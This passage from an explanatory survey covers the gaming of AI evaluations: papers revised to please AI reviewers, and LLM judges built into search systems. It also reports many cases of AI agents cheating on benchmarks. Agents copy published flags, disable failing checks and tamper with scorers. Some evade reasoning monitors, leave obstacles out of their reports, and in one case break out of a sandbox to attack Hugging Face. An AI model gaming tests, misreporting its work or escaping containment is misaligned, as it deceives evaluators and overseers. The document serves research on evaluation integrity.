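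Yang and colleagues set stricter limits on what their system could change. It could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, provided it added no unsupported scientific claims. It could rephrase the methods and the analysis of results but had to preserve the facts, and it could not change the data, figures, equations or proofs. In each round, the system collected three AI reviews, identified recurring complaints, and edited the paper to address them. It kept the new version only if the reviews improved, and ran for at most eight rounds. They tested it on more than 500 unpublished papers with middling AI scores.

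| AI reviewer | Average score before | Average score after | Papers that gained at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

Across the three reviewers, 75.1% of papers gained at least one point, and the average gain was 1.21 points. Keeping the best of several noisy scores inflates a result, as in the worked example of selection, but these scores varied so little that this could add only about 0.2 points.

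Revising repeatedly in response to the reviewer's complaints raised scores much more than a single rewrite. With Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, on a smaller set of papers, one rewrite in the style of Baumann and colleagues gained 0.33 points and the full system gained 1.53. A third system, which made edits from a fixed list of common ones for the same number of rounds and was not told to game the reviewer, gained 0.90. An author with no intention of cheating could therefore get much of the increase.

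Edits that changed how a paper presented its importance worked better than polishing the prose. One paper first scored 3, and the reviewer criticised it for testing on only two datasets. The revised version reported the same experiments but described the two datasets as complementary. The reviewer then listed this as a strength, although it still called the experiments narrow, and the score rose to 6.

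The edits were less reliable at removing criticism. The AI reviewers gave papers more credit for their strengths in 86% of rounds, but criticized them more harshly in 32%. When a paper's weakness was a missing experiment, its score tended to level off at 5.0 to 5.5, just below a marginal acceptance, so the reviewers were still somewhat sensitive to the evidence.

To check that the content had stayed fixed, Yang and colleagues asked three people to compare 30 pairs of versions without knowing which was the original. The methods and experimental setups were nearly identical, scoring 1.87 and 1.93 out of 2 for similarity, but the conclusions and main claims scored only 0.97. Only 20 of the 30 pairs met the researchers' own threshold for having the same content. The researchers treat the changed claims as a matter of presentation, which is hard to accept because a paper's claims are part of its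 science. It is also unclear whether the new claims were better or worse, since some of the permitted edits made conclusions more assertive and others toned down claims that were too strong.

### Where revision fails

Hatzel and colleagues found a much weaker effect. They had an open model, Qwen-3.6-35B, review 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, the review system for the main conferences on language processing. The editing and reviewing then continued for ten rounds. They also had the model review the unedited papers ten times to see how much scores change by chance.

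| Instructions for editing | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Substantive changes neither forbidden nor encouraged | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Any change, including fabrication | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Superficial changes only | 22% | 42% | 36% |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after superficial editing, but 27% rose without any editing. Compared with no editing, the share of papers whose scores rose was nine percentage points higher, and the share whose scores fell was six points lower. Only this kind of editing had a statistically significant effect across the whole sample at the researchers' strict threshold. It worked best on papers that the human process had rejected, of which 42% rose and 19% fell.

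Allowing the editing model to fabricate helped less than the researchers expected. The model mostly added descriptions of experiments that nobody had run. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that these additions contradicted other parts of the paper, or that the model's safety training kept it from inventing more convincing evidence.

The two studies' effects are hard to compare directly because they used different papers, reviewers and rating scales. The results probably differ partly because Hatzel and colleagues edited the latest draft in every round, even if its score had fallen. Yang and colleagues always returned to the best version so far, which gives an author a considerable advantage because failed revisions are discarded.

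### Agreement among AI reviewers

Human reviewers make many mistakes, but often different ones, so their errors partly cancel out and a trick that works on one may fail on another. Baumann and colleagues argue that AI reviewers lack this protection because they agree with each other too much.

One study compared the wording and meaning of reviews of different papers, using all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026. A detection company had labelled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. These were only slightly more alike than the others, scoring 0.486 against 0.467 on a scale where 1 means identical.

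The difference was larger when they generated new reviews for their 60 papers. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88 when AI models wrote them and 0.81 when people did. GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers had a similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for human reviews. One stock phrase appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the experiment used only two models and one prompt.

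AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. Hatzel and colleagues point out that human reviewers' scores, in a subsample of the same data, had a correlation of about 0.14 with each other. The AI reviewers therefore agreed with people about as much as people agreed with each other, and agreed among themselves much more.

Despite that agreement, average AI scores predicted acceptance less accurately than average human scores did. Among 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, the AUC was 0.71 for AI scores and 0.82 for human scores. The comparison somewhat favours the human scores, because the committees deciding on acceptance saw mostly human reviews.

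Agreement between models makes gaming easier because an author does not need to know which one will review the paper. In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues had other models review papers that their system had optimised against one model. The average gain was 0.88 points, compared with 1.42 from the original model. The gain varied with the pair of models and was 0.13 in the weakest case.

If many authors revise for the same few models, their papers may also become more alike. Baumann and colleagues found that rewriting raised the average similarity between the papers' abstracts and introductions from 0.497 to 0.529. Greater similarity could put unconventional papers at a disadvantage, even if each rewrite makes a paper easier to read.

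### Papers with no research behind them

Unlike the experiments above, which began with real papers, *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used papers that GPT-5 wrote about experiments that never took place, with invented data and figures. Three other OpenAI models reviewed them. To set a realistic standard for acceptance, the researchers first ran the reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. They chose one threshold to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%, and a slightly lower one at which a paper had at least an even chance of being accepted by people.

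The reviewers most often accepted papers that reported exaggerated improvements, passing 67.0% of them at the stricter threshold and 82.0% at the looser one. At the stricter threshold, they accepted between 32% and 54% of papers with other kinds of fabrication, so even the least successful kind was accepted about as often as real submissions.

At least one of the three reviewers raised an integrity concern in 31% to 52% of papers, depending on the kind of fabrication. But these concerns often had little effect on the score. When o4-mini, one of the reviewers, raised a concern, it still gave an accepting score at least half the time. Jiang and colleagues then added an explicit check for fabrication to the review instructions and tested it on a mixture of real and fabricated papers. The share of papers with a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%.

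The writing model never saw any reviews, so these rates show how often the reviewers accepted bad work before anyone optimised papers against them. The reviewing models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. In *Review Arcade*, by contrast, permission to fabricate helped little. The difference may be that inventing a whole paper is easier than adding false evidence to a real one, because the writer can make the invented parts fit together from the start.

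### Developers who build the judge into their system

Developers can optimise for a judge by making it part of their product. This has happened in search research, where evaluators increasingly use language models to decide which documents are relevant to a query, a job that once required human assessors. A search system can use the same kind of model to sort its results. Developers may also train on a judge's labels, which adds the risks of training against a judge. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that parts of the Bing search engine learn from labels that a language model produced.

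Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, simulated what happens when every developer does this. They took the 60 best retrieval systems from a 2024 track of TREC, a long-running series of shared evaluations. A judge called UMBRELA and human assessors ranked the original systems in much the same order. The researchers measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is

τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in opposite order).

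For the original systems, τ was 0.84, so the rankings disagreed on about 8% of pairs. The researchers then used UMBRELA's grades to re-sort the documents each system had found. The systems improved according to the human assessors' grades, so an operator would have good reason to adopt the method.

When UMBRELA also graded the re-sorted results, its ranking of the systems disagreed with the human one on 18% of pairs, and τ fell to 0.63. Among the top 20 systems, where a competition is decided, τ was only 0.44, meaning the two rankings disagreed on about 28% of pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades, where 1 is perfect, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades.

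UMBRELA's own grades had determined the order of each list, so every list was correctly ordered by the grades it was then scored against. UMBRELA's mistakes remained, but they no longer lowered any system's score. Some of the disagreement may instead arise because re-sorting every system in the same way makes the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder for any evaluator to rank, but this doesn't explain the near-perfect scores.

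*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how a whole field could make its judge unreliable by building systems with it. Researchers first show that the judge's ratings of existing systems match people's ratings. Developers then find that the judge's signals improve their products and adopt them widely. The judge's ratings were a good guide to the old systems, but the new ones use the same criteria for relevance as the judge and start to score higher because of it. An inferior system can then reach the top of the leaderboard with no obvious sign of a problem. Although every developer may have made a real improvement, the ranking can become useless for choosing between their systems.

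The problem gets worse when developers know the judge's instructions or answers. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches documents and writes reports with citations. A judge checked whether the reports covered a list of facts that people had chosen and whether the citations supported the text. When the system used the judge's own prompts to discard sentences that would fail, its citation score rose by 18% to 20%. When the researchers also gave it the list of facts, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure.

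The researchers regard those scores as artefacts, but they disagreed about the reports themselves. They compared two reports on the same topic, only one of which was written with the inside information, and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts. One researcher found the citations in the report written with the inside information more trustworthy. Early results from TREC 2025 are similarly mixed. In one track, an automated judge gave all the methods that filtered citations scores between 0.97 and 0.99. In another, human assessors gave different versions of the system scores ranging from 0.59 to 0.80. The tracks are not directly comparable, but the human scores still differed clearly between versions, while the automated judge's scores were all close to the maximum.

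*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that varied prompts and panels of judges offer no lasting protection, because developers can build anything the evaluator uses into their own systems. It makes an exception for human judgment, which is too broad because a model can also learn from human judgments that have already been recorded. The essay's recommendation to collect new human judgments of the current systems in every cycle avoids this problem.

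### Telling improvement from gaming

Authors could fairly object that they have always written with reviewers in mind, and that a clearer paper deserves a better score for clarity. An AI reviewer's criticisms may also be right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature family journals. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human reviewer's on nearly half of the papers. But AI reviewers also made criticisms that were wrong or unclear, and an author who revises to satisfy a wrong criticism may get a higher score while making the paper worse.

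*APRES* (2026) provides the best evidence that revision with AI can improve papers. People compared original papers with AI-revised versions without knowing which was which, and a majority preferred the revision in 287 of 364 pairs. The revisions seem to have helped most with presentation, clarity and argument. These results suggest that not every higher score comes from gaming. But readers can prefer a version because it is easier to follow, without checking whether its claims are true.

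A higher score from a second AI reviewer is much weaker evidence that a paper has improved. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an AI system revised 30 papers using one AI reviewer's feedback, and that reviewer's scores rose by 1.16 points. Scores from a different AI reviewer, whose feedback the system never saw, rose by 0.65 points, or 56% as much. *AppliedScientist* interprets this as a real gain in quality. It may be, but both reviewers may have responded to the same superficial features. In the transfer test by Yang and colleagues, papers with the same experiments kept a similar share of their gain, about 62%, when other models reviewed them.

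Improvement is easier to tell from gaming when people blindly assess the work before and after revision, or when an experiment keeps the content fixed, so that a higher score for scientific merit must come from the presentation. Among the studies of papers, only *APRES* includes a blind human comparison of quality. Hatzel and colleagues used instructions to keep the content fixed in one of their settings, and Yang and colleagues controlled it more strictly, though their own audit found exceptions. Neither team had people score the revised papers. Baumann and colleagues neither kept the content fixed nor had people score the revisions. The retrieval experiment by Dietz and colleagues is stronger than any of these because it changed only the order of the documents and used human grades to measure the result.

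Human reviewers can also be wrong, and a busy one might be persuaded that two datasets are enough because the authors call them complementary. But if human scores rose as much as AI scores for papers whose content had not changed, it would be hard to argue that the authors had exploited a weakness specific to AI reviewers. Hatzel and colleagues consider this comparison the best experiment but virtually impossible to run. A conference could come close by sending the original and revised versions to separate human panels, much as NeurIPS sent identical papers to two committees in 2021.

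## Agents that look up answers or satisfy the scorer without doing the task

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser and a command line. Unlike an author revising a paper to please an AI reviewer, who can change only the paper, an agent can sometimes look up the answer or interfere with the program that checks it. Most agent benchmarks use scorers, so persuasive writing doesn't help, but an agent can still pass a scorer's check without having the skill the check is meant to measure.

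### Solution contamination and grader gaming

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, searched its records of past evaluations for cases of cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, so that success no longer measures the intended skill. They divide cheating into solution contamination and grader gaming.

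Solution contamination occurs when a model finds information that improperly reveals the answer. Cybench consists of puzzles from past hacking competitions, in which competitors break into a practice system to find a secret string called a flag. People have published walkthroughs of many of these puzzles, and CAISI caught two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, looking them up and submitting the flags they found. Unlike having the answers in the training data, this can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model. Models can also find answers without the internet. CAISI once accidentally left a flag in a configuration file, and agents found it.

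In grader gaming, a model produces something that the scorer accepts but that doesn't do the task. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made one of the program's internal checks fail. It disabled the check, and its solution passed the tests.

In the first of these examples, the scorer correctly accepted the flag, but a correct flag doesn't prove that the model can break into systems. When o4-mini disabled the check, the scorer accepted bad work, which is an ordinary false positive. A better scorer would have caught o4-mini, but no check of the final answer can distinguish a flag the model got by breaking in from one it copied.

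### Why tools give a model more room

A model that only answers questions may remember an answer from training or write a wrong one persuasively, but it can't look up the answer or alter the scorer. An agent needs files, software and often an internet connection to do its work, and any of these may contain a shortcut. CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software their tasks required. In two cases, o3 used the connection to read a newer version of the code that already included the bug fix.

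Scorers for agents also tend to check only the final state of the workspace, not how the agent reached it. In CVE-Bench, agents have to exploit a known software flaw, and the scorer checks for an effect on the target server, such as it becoming unresponsive. In CAISI's private version of the benchmark, several models produced the effect by cruder means, without using the flaw. Longer tasks give agents more opportunities to satisfy the scorer without doing the task. In a study by the security company Dreadnode, described in the next part, agents used their tools about 56 times per task.

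### How often agents cheat

CAISI found low rates of successful cheating. Its staff had a language model search the transcripts, which record everything an agent did, and people confirmed each successful case. Cheating produced a successful solution in 0.3% of Cybench transcripts and 4.8% of CVE-Bench transcripts. On SWE-bench Verified, solution contamination accounted for 0.1% and grader gaming for 0.2%. Hamin and Edelman call these figures lower bounds because the search may have missed cases. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag without solving the puzzle, and none succeeded.

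The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts to cheat in its own hacking tasks, whether or not they worked. AISI ran each of five leading models 475 times, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). A language model read each run and looked for actions outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models attempted to cheat. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The measured rates are lower bounds, since AISI tuned its monitor to avoid false alarms and expects that it missed some attempts.

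AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was allowed, which AISI says may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was not much more helpful, because they often didn't discuss the action before taking it. Some did consider whether it was cheating and went ahead anyway. In one case, a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, but the model persisted and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

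The highest of these figures comes from Dreadnode's *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), which gave 22 models the same 23 Cybench puzzles of medium difficulty and tools for searching the web. A judge read every transcript, a simple program searched for signs of cheating that the judge had missed, and people settled the doubtful cases. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts (41.5%), but they cheated in 78 of those passes (37.1%). Excluding these leaves 132 passes, or 26.1% of attempts. Every model cheated at least once except one, which solved no puzzles.

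Not all of this is clearly cheating. Of the 167 attempts counted as cheating, 161 involved searching the web, and nobody had told the models not to use their search tool this way. Either way, a score that includes flags copied from walkthroughs overstates how well a model can hack a system that nobody has written about.

Dreadnode's cheating rate is far higher than CAISI's, even on the same benchmark. CAISI found cheating in 0.3% of all transcripts, and the equivalent figure for Dreadnode is 78 out of 506, or 15.4%. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier audits partly to counting failed attempts, but that can't explain this comparison, which includes only passes. Newer models and ready-made search tools probably contributed. The researchers also defined cheating more broadly, counting any search that named the competition, even if the model didn't use a published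 solution.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. AISI saw no clear trend, and neither did Kouremetis and colleagues. However, NIST describes a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. The researchers had altered benchmark tasks so that no honest solution existed and any pass had to come from a shortcut. These results may differ because the altered tasks reveal only successful cheating, whereas the other two studies counted attempts. More capable models may be better at cheating without being more likely to try it.

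### Telling agents not to cheat

Dreadnode repeated its test with two kinds of instruction. In the standard one, it told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the answer or read it from the test's files. In the severe one, it listed the forbidden actions in more detail, said that the evaluators were monitoring the test, and threatened automatic failure.

| | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
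|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with any cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Pass rate without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The bottom row suggests that 26.1% was too low an estimate of what the models could do, because many of them had looked up answers to puzzles they were able to solve. Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest example. With no instruction, it passed 19 of the 23 puzzles but cheated on 11 of those 19, so Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated 2.4 times. Under the standard instruction it passed 20 puzzles, and the audit found no cheating in them. Its original score was therefore close to what it could achieve without cheating, although the original runs were poor evidence of that.

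The models' honest ability as a group was probably closer to 36% than to either original figure. This assumes that the audit also caught most of the cheating in the later runs, which is less certain if the instructions made models hide it more carefully. Each model tried each puzzle only once per condition. The researchers estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four puzzles by chance, so the averages are more reliable than most of the results for individual models.

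Even under the severe instruction, eight models passed at least one puzzle by cheating, and on seven occasions a model mentioned the rule and then broke it. Attempts involving web search fell from 161 to 25, while attempts involving searches of the test's files and systems rose from 15 to 20. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the instructions led some models to switch from one kind of cheating to the other. Seven models did search the test's files only under the severe instruction, but the overall rise is small enough to be due to chance.

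### One model with three time horizons

An evaluation by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, shows how difficult it can be to correct a score even after the evaluator detects cheating. METR summarises a model's ability in software as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

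| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, although they come from the same runs. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. That is a sensible rule for deciding what earns credit, but using it to measure ability assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 show how wrong this assumption can be, since the same rule would have credited it with eight puzzles instead of 20. Counting the cheating runs as successes makes the opposite assumption. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

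The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. Because there are so few long tasks, a model that cheats on a handful of them can change the result for the whole suite.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was probably the best option available, but cheating may have affected those scores too. Rerunning the tasks with stricter instructions or a more secure workspace would give better evidence than reclassifying the old runs, provided the model then stopped cheating.

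### Scorers that accept no work at all

Cheating requires both a flaw in the test and a model inclined to use it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the tests separately from the models, using their tool BenchJack. It has a coding agent study how a benchmark's scorer works and then build a program that gets the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The program must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

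In April 2026 the team published results for eight benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the program scored 100% or nearly 100% on six of them. It scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use. A month later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, extended the audit to ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine, including OSWorld.

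These results show flaws in the scorers. They don't measure how often ordinary models cheat, because the researchers had directed the agent to look for flaws. If a scorer gives full marks to a program that did nothing, full marks alone can't show that a model did the work. The same benchmark may still give accurate results for a model that doesn't try to exploit it.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws, but a small number of them caused most of the damage. Most flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark. The worst usually came from the benchmark's basic design. In some benchmarks, the agent and the scorer shared a workspace, so the agent could interfere with the scoring. In others, the scorer relied on test results that the agent could change.

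The researchers then had another agent repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked again, and the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four were better designed, keeping the agent well away from the scorer. After up to three rounds, fewer than 10% of their tasks were exploitable, and on two of the benchmarks BenchJack could no longer exploit any. Other attackers might still find exploits that BenchJack missed, and the improvement on OSWorld between April and May shows that a later attacker may do better.

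Models use such flaws in practice. Wang, Li and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fixes from the project's recorded history.

### CheatBench and Gray Swan's benchmark

Evaluators have recently begun to build tests for cheating. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, released CheatBench in September 2026. It covers ten kinds of task, in areas such as mathematics, research, programming and professional work, and each contains a planted shortcut to a ready-made answer. Nothing expressly forbids the model from using the shortcut, so the benchmark tests whether the model recognises that doing so would defeat the purpose of the task.

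The first results were poor for every model, with cheating rates from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for xAI's Grok 4.6, according to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026). In an example connected with the benchmark, a Claude Opus model had failed seven times to design a protein when it found a file of another agent's designs. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, then opened the file. By October, the range had widened. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives the lowest rate as 11%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the next lowest as 39%, for Muse Spark 1.3. Grok was at 78%.

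Gray Swan, an AI safety company, published a similar comparison in December with much lower rates for the best models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which each variant runs five times. A model fails if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

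OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did something of this kind in 0.8% of scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each did so in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the leading models is uncertain. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

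### Why the rates differ so much

The contrast between 48.2% for one Astra model and 0.8% for another is hard to interpret because the September results predate GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 was run on both tests, so it allows a fairer comparison. Its rates were 11% and 4.1%, a much smaller difference.

The two tests seem to disagree about OpenAI's models. In October, every model on CheatBench except Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of at least 39%, while OpenAI had the four lowest rates on Gray Swan's test. Newer versions may explain part of the difference. The results may also differ because the tests count different things. Using a ready-made answer that nobody has forbidden is a milder offence than tampering with a scorer or deleting a colleague's file, and a model that follows explicit rules closely but infers few unstated ones would do badly on CheatBench and well on Gray Swan's test. Mantas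 Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that developers have made models extremely keen to follow instructions, and that simply telling them to do their own work can help.

Cheating rates also depend on the kind of task. On CheatBench, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks and 100% of knowledge-work tasks such as writing reports, so an average over ten kinds of task depends heavily on which ten the designers chose. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used tasks with more natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates between 0% and 13.9% across 13 models. Most of these models were older than those on CheatBench, so their lower rates probably don't mean they were more honest.

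A single evaluator can find very different rates of cheating across its own tests. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks in 2025 and in more than 30% on its AI research tasks. METR also looked for cheating differently in the two sets, as its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains. On the research tasks, staff inspected suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where those scores had revealed cheating. Reading every run uncovered many more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not raised the score. On the general tasks, scores could not exceed 1, so a high score was not suspicious, and METR used another model to search for cheating.

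A cheating rate therefore depends on the model, the test, its instructions and the method of detection. It is reasonable to compare models within one test, but usually not to compare figures from different tests.

### Honest habits or familiar tests

A low rate of detected cheating could mean that a model has learned not to take shortcuts, that it recognises this kind of test and behaves well in it, or that it cheats in ways the evaluator misses. The detected rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of cheating that the evaluator catches. A detected rate of 0.8% could come from a model that cheats in 1% of runs when the evaluator catches 80% of the cheating, or from one that cheats in 8% of runs when the evaluator catches 10%.

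GPT-6.2 Astra gives some reason for concern. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It performed about as well as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. A test of tampering and boundary-crossing could easily miss this form of dishonesty.

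This doesn't prove that the 0.8% is misleading. A model can know that it is in a test and behave the same way outside it, and some of the offences that Gray Swan counts, such as deleting another team's file, leave obvious traces whatever the model writes in its reasoning. It is more plausible that the model's recognition of the test explains the figure than that the model concealed offences. To check this, an evaluator would need to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, or in tests that it can't tell apart from ordinary use. Gray Swan's figures don't include such a comparison.

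Dreadnode's experiment gives indirect evidence that avoiding detection is not the only reason models refrain from cheating. The standard instruction, which did not mention monitoring, cut cheating attempts from 33.0% to 18.6%. The severe instruction cut them further, to 8.5%, but this drop is harder to explain because that instruction added a warning about monitoring, a threat and a more detailed list of forbidden actions. Testing the list without the warning would help show whether models were following the rules or avoiding detection.

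It is also uncertain how far good behaviour in one setting extends to others. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the argument that cheating when little is at stake is a warning that a model may cheat when the stakes are higher. But good behaviour at low stakes doesn't show that a model will behave well at higher ones. Someone who had tested Fable 5.1 only on games, for example, would have concluded that it rarely cheats. Models may also behave differently in long runs with many agents. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive its scorer. Some of them broke out of their isolated workspace and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These were earlier models than GPT-6.2 Astra,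 but 25 scenarios can't establish that the newer model would behave better in such conditions.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have detected worse behaviour. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to evade detection. This reasoning makes almost any result look bad, and developers who really had reduced cheating would get little credit for it. METR says that deep access to the developer's internal systems would help settle whether cheating had really fallen, but an outside benchmark run only on the finished model does not provide that access.

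## How the contents of one test session reach the next

Test material can reach a new session through the model's training data, web pages, files left in the workspace, the agent's stored memory, infrastructure shared between runs, and the operator. Each channel needs its own fix. For example, wiping an agent's memory does not remove an answer the model learned in training.

### Training data

Developers train language models on text and code collected from the web. If that data includes a benchmark's questions, its reference answers or transcripts of earlier runs, what the model learns from them carries over to every later session.

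In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly for this reason, and advised other developers to stop too. The benchmark takes its tasks from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the original fix, and passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI staff first noticed signs of leakage when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks they considered almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a new option with a particular name, which the bug report did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which later version of the software had introduced that option.

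OpenAI then had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 about every task. GPT-5 could see the real fix and had 15 turns to draw out details. One judge rated how much new information the replies contained, and in the strongest cases another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task after GPT-5 gave it only the task's identification number.

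This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points that was worth. It may have mattered most on tasks with faulty tests. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an older model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mainly tests that required details missing from the bug report. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If no model could pass those without having seen them before, a model new to the benchmark could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so close to that limit that a model trained on the original fixes would have an advantage that better programming skill couldn't match.

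To keep a benchmark out of training data, its creators can put it behind a password or add a canary string, a unique piece of text that marks the file for developers to filter out. Both methods work only if everyone who copies the benchmark cooperates. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) found public copies of two benchmarks from which third parties had removed the canary. Privately written tests are safer but expensive. OpenAI gives the example of GDPval, for which professionals wrote the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the work.

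Meanwhile, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The same probing had found fewer traces of leakage there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, this time because of faulty tasks. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate had still risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, but on others the easiest way to pass may be to know the original solution.

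Deciding whether to publish transcripts is harder because publishing them also helps people catch cheating. CAISI notes that public logs of SWE-bench submissions let outsiders later assess how a flaw in the benchmark had affected the leaderboard. Han and colleagues warn that shared logs can spread a benchmark beyond its original source, yet they published the complete logs of their own experiments so that others could audit them. As a compromise, CAISI suggests that evaluators publish transcripts for only a representative sample of tasks. It also suggests that benchmark developers release written solutions only on request.

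### Answers retrieved during the test

A model that never saw a benchmark in training may still find it with a search engine. Han and colleagues at Scale AI use the term "search-time contamination" for cases where a search during the test returns clues to the answer that come from the test itself.

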